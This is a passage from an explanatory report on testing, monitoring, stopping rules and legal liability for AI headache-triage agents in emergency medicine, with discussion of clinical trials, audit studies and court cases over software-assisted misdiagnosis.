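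An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel thought their choice was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Officers evidently often made poor decisions despite good advice, which may help to explain the small effect. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, so the trial provides no direct evidence on giant cell arteritis and very little on stroke.

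A similar trial could not use missed haemorrhages as its main outcome, because it would need too many patients. If doctors miss 2% of haemorrhages and an agent halves that rate, a trial would need about 4,600 patients with haemorrhage to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many would mean enrolling about 460,000 ordinary headache patients. Counting every missed serious cause of headache would make the trial more manageable. If doctors miss 5% of these and the agent halves the rate, the trial would need about 1,800 seriously ill patients, which would mean enrolling about 25,000 with headache.

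Randomising clinicians or departments further increases the number of patients needed, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The multiplier is 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of patients per clinician and r measures how similar their outcomes are. With 91 patients per clinician, as in Kenya, and an r of 0.01, the trial needs 1.9 times as many patients. Researchers still randomise clinicians because a clinician who has used the agent with some patients is likely to apply what they learned from it to patients in the control group.

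The realistic choice is a trial across several departments that measures frequent outcomes, such as the time from arrival to CT, the share of patients with a serious cause who are assigned the right urgency, and the number of unnecessary scans. An independent committee should review deaths and missed diagnoses during the trial and have the power to stop it. The agent has failed if patients get their scans sooner but the department sends more patients with strokes home.

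### What the reporting guidelines require

Four checklists cover these stages. They tell researchers what to disclose, and many medical journals ask for them.

| Checklist | Where it applies | What researchers must report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies that build or test a language model, including tests on past cases | The exact model and version, the instructions it received, where the data came from, and who judged its answers and how |
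| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | How patients entered the study, how researchers established the true diagnosis, how they prepared and divided the data, and whether accuracy differs between groups of patients |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real clinicians and patients | Who used the system and with what training, how often they followed it, its errors and harms, and any changes to it during the study |
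| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | The version, how the system handled poor or missing inputs, what skill its users needed, how its output fed into decisions, and an analysis of its errors |

A hospital can use the same checklists when it questions a vendor. They require the vendor to say which model version produced its results and how many cleared patients it followed up. But none of the checklists sets a minimum accuracy, so a report on an agent that misses half of all haemorrhages could still meet every STARD-AI requirement.

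### Finding missed diagnoses after launch

The easiest sign of a missed diagnosis to detect is a patient who comes back. The American stroke study described earlier showed that visits for headache and dizziness cluster in the days before a stroke admission. Hospitals already search for such patterns with "triggers", rules that pick out records more likely to contain an error, such as those showing an admission within 72 hours of going home. Most of these records contain no error, so someone has to read many charts to find the ones that do.

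*Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis* (2025) tested whether a language model could do the first reading of records from ten American emergency departments. Emergency physicians judged which cases contained a missed opportunity, and Claude Sonnet 4 then assessed the same cases with a standard set of instructions.

| Trigger | Misses the model caught (95% interval) | Share of its flags that were real misses |
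|---|---|---|
| Back within 72 hours and admitted | 85.7% (65.4–95.0) | 19.8% |
| Back within 10 days and in intensive care | 100% (56.6–100) | 27.8% |
| Moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 55.6% (33.7–75.4) | 26.3% |

For the 72-hour trigger, the percentages imply that physicians would read about 91 charts instead of 190 and find 18 of the 21 misses. At the median of five minutes per chart, this would save about eight hours. The model overlooked nearly half of the errors in patients who deteriorated on a ward. The 100% for intensive-care returns appears to be based on five cases.

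The researchers also built a trigger for people who came back within nine days with a condition whose outcome depends on good emergency care. The model flagged 110 of 207 visits, and a blinded review of a sample suggested that 45% of its flags were real misses. This design is the closest to what is needed for headache. A hospital could search for every admission with a haemorrhage, stroke, giant cell arteritis or sudden loss of sight, then check whether the patient had contact with the agent in the previous 30 days.

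Triggers cannot find patients who never come back, so a hospital should also phone a random sample of the people the agent cleared. If 0.5% of them have a serious cause, 50 calls a month will find about three missed patients a year. The reviewing model should preferably come from a different supplier than the agent, since two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

### Auditing one AI with several others

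An audit can be no more reliable than the reference answers it uses. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tried to check a commercial Viz.ai program for detecting bleeding on head CTs. The program had processed 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models each classified the radiologist's conclusion as reporting a bleed or not. The researchers then compared the program's result with the models' majority vote.

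Voting helped somewhat. The program's agreement score (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.571 against the vote of all nine models and 0.522 against GPT-4o alone. The program's output was identical in both cases, so a hospital that changed its auditing model could see the score fall even though the program had not got worse. Voting also does not correct errors that most of the models make, and many of them mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull because the instructions did not explain the difference.

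Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mainly those where the program and the models disagreed. They could not tell from 236 of these reports (14%) whether the patient had a bleed. Some reports said only that nothing had changed. The radiologists who wrote the reports had seen the program's result first. If the program missed a faint bleed and the radiologist then missed it too, the audit would count the case as correct.

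Flanders and colleagues describe another team's audit of 332,809 scans in which people checked 200 that the program had flagged. Checking only flagged scans can measure false alarms but not missed cases. A hospital auditing a headache agent also has to sample patients the agent cleared, and check what happened to them later rather than rely on the note a doctor wrote after reading the agent's advice.

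### Retesting after each update

Results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next, so contracts should let the hospital keep a named version until it has tested the new one. The developer first repeats the tests on simulated patients. The hospital then runs both versions on the same stored cases and examines those where their advice differs. If the versions disagree on 90 of 3,000 headache cases, a clinician can review those 90 in about a day.

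The stored cases should come from many hospitals. Even if a new version missed none of Nordland's 58 haemorrhages, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. The collection also needs new cases every year, and the developer should not see all of them. After testing on the stored cases, the new version can run silently beside the old one for a few weeks before replacing it.

Regulators have begun to allow for regular updates. In the United States, a developer can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for specified future changes along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Such a plan is better suited to revising a question about jaw pain than to switching to a new language model, because nobody can list a new model's effects in advance.

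Performance can also change without an update. A new ambulance contract may bring sicker patients, or a redesigned triage form may drop the box for onset time. Weekly counts reveal these changes much sooner than missed diagnoses do. A service that handles 10,000 headache cases a year sees about 190 a week. If the share with no recorded onset time rises from 5% to 15%, the weekly count rises from about 10 to 29, and staff can notice before anyone is harmed.

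### Incident reports and stopping rules

When a device may have contributed to a death, an American hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It reports serious injuries to the manufacturer, which normally has 30 days to inform the FDA. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to report most serious incidents within 15 days and deaths within ten, much the same deadlines as in the EU. British clinicians and patients can also report directly to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

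These duties depend on someone connecting the harm to the software. A doctor who admits a patient with a burst aneurysm may not know that an agent told the patient to rest two days earlier. The agent's advice should appear in the medical record, and every match from the look-back search should go to the clinical safety officer. In the United States, an agent that is exempt from the device rules is also outside the mandatory reporting system, so the hospital should require equivalent reports in its contract.

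The hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a reputation or a budget to defend. The telephone agent in the hazard log handles about 100 haemorrhages a year, so at a true miss rate of 1% it would miss one in an average year. The chance of four or more misses in a year would be only 2%, so a rule to stop at the fourth miss would seldom stop an acceptable agent. But if the true miss rate were 5%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of a year passing without triggering the rule.

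Counting alone is therefore too slow, and few hospitals would want to explain why they waited for a fourth patient. A better set of rules would be:

- after any missed haemorrhage, stroke or case of giant cell arteritis, a clinician reviews the conversation within one working day
- if the cause could affect other patients, such as a question that the agent has stopped asking, the hospital suspends the agent the same day
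- two misses within three months suspend it whatever the cause
- a doubling of missing onset times, or of emergency referrals, suspends the latest update and restores the previous version
- the nurse in charge can switch the agent off at any hour without asking the supplier

If one miss is expected a year, the two-miss rule has about a 3% chance of being triggered by chance alone in any given quarter, or roughly one false suspension every ten years. That rate is acceptable if staff can manage without the agent, so the hospital needs enough nurses who still triage headaches themselves, and it should practise switching to them before a suspension makes it necessary.

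## Claims against clinicians and hospitals for a missed diagnosis

Suspending a faulty agent protects the next patient, but a patient who has already come to harm usually has to sue to get compensation. In the United States and England the usual claim is for negligence, and the patient has to prove four things:

- duty: the clinician or hospital was responsible for her care
- breach: the care fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances
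- causation: competent care would have spared her the harm
- damage: she suffered a loss that money can compensate, such as disability or lost earnings

The claimant must show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true, and nearly always needs doctors to testify as experts on breach and causation. Software is not a legal person, so the court looks at what the people and organisations involved with it did.

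Some American states make claims over emergency care harder to win. In Georgia, a patient suing over emergency care given in an emergency department must prove gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence.

### One discharge, several versions

Suppose a 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a headache that began suddenly 14 hours earlier. An agent takes her history and rates her as low risk. The doctor reads the rating, diagnoses migraine and sends her home without a scan. Two days later her aneurysm bleeds again and leaves her severely disabled.

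Duty and damage are easy to prove here. Breach is not much harder to prove, because either her age or the sudden onset alone would call for investigation under the Ottawa rule. The agent's rating is a weak excuse, since a competent doctor would have asked how the headache began. The excuse would be stronger if the hospital had told staff that the agent could safely rule out a haemorrhage, but that would strengthen the case against the hospital.

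Causation depends on what would have happened if the doctor had acted competently. In the British study of sudden headache, CT scans done 12 to 18 hours after onset found 94% of haemorrhages. Suppose also that surgeons would have treated 90% of such patients before the second bleed, and that 80% of those treated would have gone on to live independently (both figures are invented). The chance that competent care would have spared her the disability is then 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68%. This is above 50%, so she proves causation and can recover her full loss. If the second bleed had come three hours after she left, surgeons might have treated only 30% of such patients in time. The chance would then be 23%, and her claim would fail even though the doctor made the same mistake.

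Other changes to the facts affect breach as well:

| What happened | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed the low rating and ordered no scan | Strong case against the doctor | Strong, if there was time to treat the aneurysm |
| The doctor ordered a CT, which was normal, and did no further tests | Disputed | She must prove that another test would have found the bleed in time |
| The agent gave a correct warning and the doctor overrode it | Depends on the doctor's reasons, but the warning makes the miss harder to defend | As in the first version |
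| The agent gave a correct warning that the doctor never saw | Weaker against a doctor who took a proper history; stronger against the hospital if its alert system failed | In a claim over the alert, she must also prove that the doctor would have acted on it |
| The agent gave a low rating that the doctor never saw | The same as if there had been no agent | The rating made no difference to the doctor's decision |

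The version with a normal CT is the most evenly balanced, because each side could find a respectable expert. In the British study, a normal scan at 14 hours left a 0.3% risk of haemorrhage, well below the average risk that emergency consultants said they would accept. But NICE tells doctors to consider a lumbar puncture at that point, and the American Heart Association strongly recommends one.

A doctor who overrides a correct warning is not automatically negligent either. If only one in 20 of an agent's warnings is correct, a doctor who asked about the onset, examined the patient and recorded a sound reason for disagreeing may have acted reasonably. This patient's history called for a scan even without the warning, so the doctor would need a very good reason for overriding it.

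The standard of care may change. Courts used to rely heavily on what doctors customarily do, but the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law gives them more room to find a custom unreasonable. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard may come to include AI. A patient could then argue that a doctor should have consulted an agent, but would need good evidence that agents find haemorrhages that doctors miss. Trials on real patients have not yet provided that evidence.

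### Why causation is often the contest

Causation is hard to prove after a delay because stroke treatments help many patients but fail to help many others. The American guideline estimates that the clot-dissolving drug helps about 8 in 100 patients. If 40 of every 100 untreated patients recover well anyway, the drug would have helped 8 of the other 60. An untreated patient with a poor outcome therefore has only a 13% chance of being someone the drug would have helped.

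Clot removal is more effective. In the pooled results of five early trials, 46% of treated patients regained independence, compared with 26.5% of the others. By the same calculation, a patient who missed the procedure and stayed dependent had about a 27% chance that it would have restored her independence. Both calculations assume that treatment makes nobody worse. The averages alone do not reach 50%, so the patient's experts have to show that she was a better candidate than most, for instance because her first scan showed little damage and a lot of tissue that could still be saved. The defence may point to her age, an unknown onset time or damage already visible on arrival.

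*Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a Georgia case in which a 47-year-old woman's family found her unresponsive at home, with weakness on her right side. She is suing the hospital, the emergency doctor and two companies, one of them a remote radiology firm. She alleges that a misread CT delayed her care, and that the doctor did not immediately order a scan of her arteries or start a transfer to a specialist stroke centre. Her lawyers argue that, with faster care, she would have been treated while brain tissue could still be saved. The allegations are unproven. If nobody knows when she was last well, experts may disagree about which treatments she could still have had.

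Claims over giant cell arteritis depend on when the patient lost sight in each eye, because lost sight seldom returns and steroids mainly protect what remains. If a woman was already blind in one eye when she first saw a doctor, and lost sight in the other a week later, she can claim only for the second loss. That loss is still enormous, because it left her completely blind. If the notes show that she could still see when a doctor should have started steroids, causation is probably easier to prove than in stroke.

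The ordinary rule gives a patient with a 51% chance of avoiding harm her full damages and a patient with a 49% chance nothing. Many American states soften this by compensating the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a case about a missed stomach cancer, the highest court in Massachusetts set out the arithmetic:

damages = full value of the loss × (chance before the negligence − chance after it).

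Under the loss-of-chance approach, if a delay cuts a patient's chance of a good outcome from 45% to 25% and the full loss is worth $2 million, she receives 20% of it, or $400,000, rather than the nothing she would receive under the ordinary rule. Texas and Florida reject this approach, and the states that accept it differ on whether it covers disability as well as death.

### What past claims and errors show

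Emergency departments missed subarachnoid haemorrhages long before anyone used language models. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites a multicentre study in which 5.4% of patients admitted with a non-traumatic subarachnoid haemorrhage had already visited an emergency department that missed it. Kowalski, Claassen and colleagues reported in 2004 that doctors had at first misdiagnosed 12% of 482 patients at a New York hospital, most often as having migraine or tension headache. Doctors had not ordered a CT in nearly three-quarters of those cases. Among patients who were fully alert at first, those who were misdiagnosed were more likely to be dead or severely disabled a year later. In a claim, a lawyer would look for a missing scan and a worse outcome, but an average difference between groups does not prove that a missed diagnosis caused one patient's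 outcome.

In 2008, Liang and Zivin found 33 American lawsuits over the clot-dissolving drug used to treat stroke. In 29 of them, the patient complained of not receiving the drug. Defendants won 21 of the 33 cases. Doctors withhold the drug far more often than they harm someone with it, so these counts do not show whether giving or withholding it carries the greater legal risk.

Haslett and colleagues reviewed 246 American stroke cases in 2019 and found that more than half ended without a payment. But settlements averaged about $1.8 million, and verdicts for patients averaged about $9.7 million. These averages probably overstate the typical payment, because legal databases miss many confidential settlements and tend to include dramatic verdicts.

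Giant cell arteritis is much rarer than stroke and presumably leads to fewer claims, so a few published settlements would be a poor guide to the usual payment. The most likely complaints are that clinicians did not ask about jaw pain or eyesight, were reassured by a normal head CT, or delayed steroids to wait for a biopsy.

### What mock jurors made of an AI's warning

Because these claims mostly predate AI, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues used invented cases to find out how jurors might react to it. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes the 1,334 participants as adults living in the United States with English as their primary language. In the experiment, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025, 652 of them read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers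 randomly assigned each person to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
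| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI warning, the share of participants siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than with no AI (P = 0.01). Telling participants that half the AI's alerts were false removed this increase. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share did not clearly differ from that with no AI (P = 0.33). Telling participants the AI's error rates had smaller effects in the cancer case, which could be due to chance with about 136 people per version. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that many people assume AI "gets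 everything perfect" until they hear how often it errs.

In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist fared best when participants learned that the AI had also missed the bleed and that only 1% of its all-clears are wrong. They presumably concluded that a bleed missed by such a reliable program must have been hard to see. But the 1% rate could badly mislead a jury in a headache case, because a program that cleared every headache patient would have the same rate if 1% of them had a subarachnoid haemorrhage. A lawyer who presents that rate should also have to present the prevalence and the program's sensitivity.

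*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. In the study, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The difference of about 22 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0002), but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

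Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, although the percentages work out to 41%. The experiment could not separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. If forming an opinion first explains the difference, an emergency doctor could get a similar benefit by recording a provisional diagnosis before opening the agent's advice, and the timestamped entry would also be useful evidence.

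Baird warns that doctors who fear that disagreeing with the AI will count against them may follow it, and that patients may then have unnecessary follow-up tests. For patients with headache, that could mean more lumbar punctures and more angiograms that find harmless aneurysms.

### How far these experiments predict verdicts

The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages. Participants read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge, discuss the case, and must decide on causation as well as breach. These differences may be one reason why defendants won most of Liang and Zivin's stroke cases, while 56% of mock jurors sided with the patient even when there was no AI.

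Group discussion could also magnify an effect. If each of 12 jurors had a 56.3% chance of favouring the patient, a majority would initially favour her in about 56% of juries, compared with about 92% if each juror's chance were 72.9%. This calculation assumes that jurors are independent and leaves out the effect of their deliberation, but it shows why a modest shift among individuals might matter a good deal in court.

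Most malpractice cases settle, so the findings may influence negotiations more than verdicts. A patient's lawyer who has a log showing that a doctor ignored a warning can ask for a larger settlement. However, all three invented cases involved a radiologist and image-reading software. Jurors might be more forgiving of an emergency doctor who disagreed with a chatbot, unless the chatbot had written "sudden onset, age 52, needs a scan" in plain English, which might make them harsher.

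### The hospital's own exposure

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. Many American emergency doctors work for outside contractors, but courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for it.

The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys an agent without checking how it performs on headache, gives staff no training or ignores reports of missed haemorrhages. A hazard log and a well-run silent trial are evidence of care, but a log that lists "accepts 'another migraine'" as a known fault is damaging if nobody acted on it. A rule to suspend the agent after two misses is also damaging if the hospital kept the agent running after a third.

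Compulsory use increases this exposure. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the agent's triage order, and the 52-year-old woman rebleeds in the waiting room because the agent put her near the bottom, the doctor may never have known she was there. Her case is much stronger against the hospital than against the doctor, because the hospital chose the agent and decided that nobody would check its low ratings.

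A 1986 federal statute requires American hospitals with emergency departments to give a medical screening examination to anyone who comes seeking treatment. If an agent sent a patient from the waiting room to a pharmacy before a qualified person had examined her, the hospital could be in breach of the statute.

Discrimination is a separate risk. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule under that section covers decision tools, including AI. The AMA explains that the rule requires "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from these tools. The duty applies to hospitals as well as doctors.

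A headache agent has to use age, because the risk of giant cell arteritis depends on it. The rule does not forbid this, but the hospital should check whether the agent wrongly dismisses stroke in younger adults. It should also check whether the agent gives women less urgent advice, which Auger and Scott found in one of the two models they tested. A breach of the rule would not by itself prove that a doctor was negligent towards a particular patient, but a hospital that never made these checks would find it hard to argue that it had monitored the agent properly.

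### The AMA's proposed shield for doctors

In October 2026, the AMA published a liability framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health organisations. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control much of how the software is built or used (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets contract clauses that shift a vendor's liability to its customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

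In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits. The association would hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

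The argument is strongest for errors that a doctor cannot see. An agent may rate a patient's condition as less serious than it is without the doctor's knowledge, or base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. The AMA has also said that worry about liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI. If an agent does reduce missed diagnoses, that hesitation harms patients.

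A doctor who acted reasonably on what she could know is not negligent under existing law. A liability shield would still help her by sparing her the cost and strain of a lawsuit. Beyond that, it would mainly protect doctors who relied on the software unreasonably, such as the one who sent the 52-year-old woman home without asking how her headache began.

Whether a doctor is protected depends on how strictly "as intended" is read. Many agents come with instructions to check their advice independently, so a strict reading would deny protection to any doctor who skipped the check. A loose reading would give doctors less reason to check, when automation bias already leads people to accept wrong advice.

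If the law shields doctors who follow the agent but not those who override it, a doctor who thinks a low rating is wrong has a legal reason to accept it. Any such shield should protect a reasonable, documented override at least as well as reliance on the agent.

Patients could also be harmed if the law protects one defendant from claims without ensuring that they can sue another. Bettelheim cites an Alabama death case in which the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. If the law had also shielded the doctors from liability, the family might have had nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance for AI companies would not solve this unless patients could also win claims against those companies.

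### How English law differs

Judges in England decide negligence claims without a jury, so the mock-jury results have little direct relevance there. Under the test for breach in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. A doctor could probably find such support for discharging the 52-year-old woman after a normal scan at 14 hours, but probably not for relying on the agent's assessment and discharging her without a scan.

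Under *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a court can reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. A court might therefore find a doctor negligent for relying on an agent that nobody had tested on haemorrhages, even if many other doctors did the same.

*Bolitho* is also relevant when an agent's alert never reaches the doctor. In that case, a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing problems and said that she would not have intubated him if she had come. The House of Lords accepted this and found that the decision not to intubate would not have been negligent, so the claim failed on causation. A doctor who never saw an alert could likewise say that she would not have ordered a scan. The patient would then have to show that any responsible doctor who saw the alert would have ordered one.

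English courts do not generally award damages for a lost chance of recovery. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis cut a man's chance of a good outcome from 42% to 25%, and he received no damages for this loss. Many patients whose stroke treatment was delayed would face the same difficulty.

A hospital's duty can begin before anyone with clinical training sees the patient. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, when a nurse should have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent disability. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give misleading information about waiting times. The same reasoning would probably apply if a language-model agent at the reception desk gave a patient with a sudden headache the wrong waiting time.

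NHS patients normally sue the hospital trust rather than the doctor, and a state scheme run by NHS Resolution pays the claim. A similar scheme has covered general practice in England since 2019. Doctors still answer to their professional regulator and need their own cover for private work. But for NHS care they already have much of the financial protection that the AMA wants, without patients losing the right to sue.

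## Claims against developers, and what contracts and insurance cover

A patient harmed by an agent's advice can also sue the agent's developer, either alone or together with the doctor and the hospital. If she used the agent at home, the developer may be the only party she can sue.

### Negligence, defects and false claims

In the United States, a patient who sues a developer for negligence alleges that the developer was careless, for example by never testing the agent on people who could not say when their headache began. In a product liability claim, the patient alleges that the agent was defective, and in many states can win even if the developer was careful. In a misrepresentation claim, the patient alleges that they relied on a false statement the developer made about the agent.

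A product can be defective because of its design or its warnings. Many courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. Suppose an agent has no information about when a woman's headache began but tells her to rest at home, and she has a burst aneurysm. Her expert could cite the fixed rule described earlier, which blocks such advice, as the alternative. A jury might well accept the 40 extra referrals per 1,000 patients that the rule produced in the earlier example. If she claims instead that the warnings were inadequate, she has to show that better ones would have changed what she or her doctor did.

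### Whether an agent is a product

Developers often argue that product liability does not apply to software because it is a service or because its output is only information, and some courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk score used in decisions about releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. Like that score, a triage agent turns facts about a person into a recommendation. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that faulty software might be.

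In the best-known ruling on a chatbot, a court refused in May 2025 to dismiss a mother's claim against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. The company had argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) notes that the app counts as a product only if the defect arises from its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as an extension of reasoning that courts had already applied to social media.

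The decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came from one trial judge early in the case. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the judge refused to let the company appeal immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the decision. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* considers the question open. It also argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, which would defeat most negligence claims as well.

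For a headache agent, design faults will be hard to separate from wrong ideas. An agent with no step for asking how fast the pain came on has a design fault. An agent that asks all the right questions and then wrongly writes "this is probably a migraine" has arguably only given a wrong opinion, although the patient's lawyer would reply that its training and instructions produced that opinion. The argument that the software is a service is probably weaker when the user is a patient, because an app offered to millions of people looks more like a consumer product than software that a company adapts and maintains for one hospital does. Even if the developer wins this argument, the patient can still sue for negligence.

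### Whether the doctor should have caught the error

Makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom the law calls a "learned intermediary". The developer of a tool that lists possible diagnoses could rely on this rule if it told doctors plainly that the list often omits giant cell arteritis. The rule covers warnings, so it gives the developer little protection against a claim that the design was defective.

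The rule also has limits. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, California's highest court held that a patient can succeed even if a stronger warning would not have changed the doctor's recommendation. She has to show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. This reasoning fits a triage score less well, because the patient never sees the score and so has no chance to refuse it.

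A developer may also argue that the doctor's own mistake was the real cause. Courts generally reject this argument if the mistake was foreseeable, and a good deal of published evidence now shows that doctors follow wrong advice from software. A jury can still divide the blame between the developer and the doctor.

Neither argument works well for an app that patients use alone, since no doctor reviews the app's advice before the patient acts on it. The developer has to warn the patient directly, in words that someone with a severe headache can follow.

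### Whether federal approval blocks the claim

Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones, and an award of damages can count as such a requirement. This defence, called pre-emption, depends on how the device reached the market:

| Route | Leading decision | Effect on claims under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Blocks most of them, but not claims that the maker broke the FDA's own requirements |
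| De Novo | None from the Supreme Court | Unsettled; may depend on the specific controls the FDA set |
| 510(k) clearance | *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Blocks few, because the FDA mainly compared the device with an older one |
| Exempt software | None needed | Blocks none, because no federal device requirement applies |

Stroke-flagging software has come to market through De Novo requests and 510(k) clearances, so pre-emption gives its makers limited protection from lawsuits. The test for pre-emption is the same whether doctors or patients use the product. But the developer of a patient app that the FDA chooses not to regulate can rely on neither pre-emption nor a doctor's involvement as a defence, and so is more exposed in court than the maker of a fully reviewed device. A company that designs its product to avoid FDA review should take this added legal risk into account.

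### The Alabama heart-screening case

The Alabama death case mentioned earlier shows how much depends on what the patient's lawyers allege. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic to find out whether he had inherited a heart defect like the one that killed his father. The clinic used a screening program licensed from the company HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

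In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise but revived the claim that the company had misrepresented its program, according to the ruling reproduced in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. Bettelheim's account, in which the licence protected the developer, leaves out the revived claim.

On negligence, the court noted that the licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise was therefore responsible only for entering the measurements correctly and for having accurate rules in its software, and Sampson's widow had not alleged a failure in either. She complained of wrong diagnoses and a failure to refer him to a cardiologist, but diagnosis and referral were the doctors' job. On appeal she argued that the program was badly designed, but her complaint had not said so and her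 experts had not supported it. Her own cardiologist testified that he did not blame HeartWise. He thought the program was built for people in their fifties and the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29.

The licence therefore gave less protection than it first appears. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of its rules, so a headache patient could allege from the start that an agent's rules were inaccurate or its design defective, and call an expert to say so. An agent that takes the history and recommends how soon to see a doctor also does much more of the doctor's work than software that sorts measurements.

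A developer with a carefully written licence can still face a jury over its marketing. The misrepresentation claim rested on HeartWise's website, where, according to the complaint, the company said that its program could detect and prevent heart attacks and strokes. Sampson's mother thought that the family had looked at the site together before booking, and the court held that a jury could conclude from this that he had relied on it. One judge disagreed, pointing out that Sampson had written "Sister" on the clinic's form when asked how he had heard of the clinic. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it led to his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the lower court.

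### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters's case involves a general chatbot and no doctor. Tech Justice Law, which represents him, gives his account in *Winters Complaint* (2026). Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, uploaded X-rays and laboratory results to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. He alleges that it diagnosed a nervous system disorder, told him to stay in a recliner and move little, and said his dizzy spells would be serious only after at least eight to ten more. In July 2025 he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors said that lack of movement had probably caused it.

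He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports. He makes eight claims:

- defective design, as strict liability and again as negligence
- failure to warn, as strict liability and again as negligence
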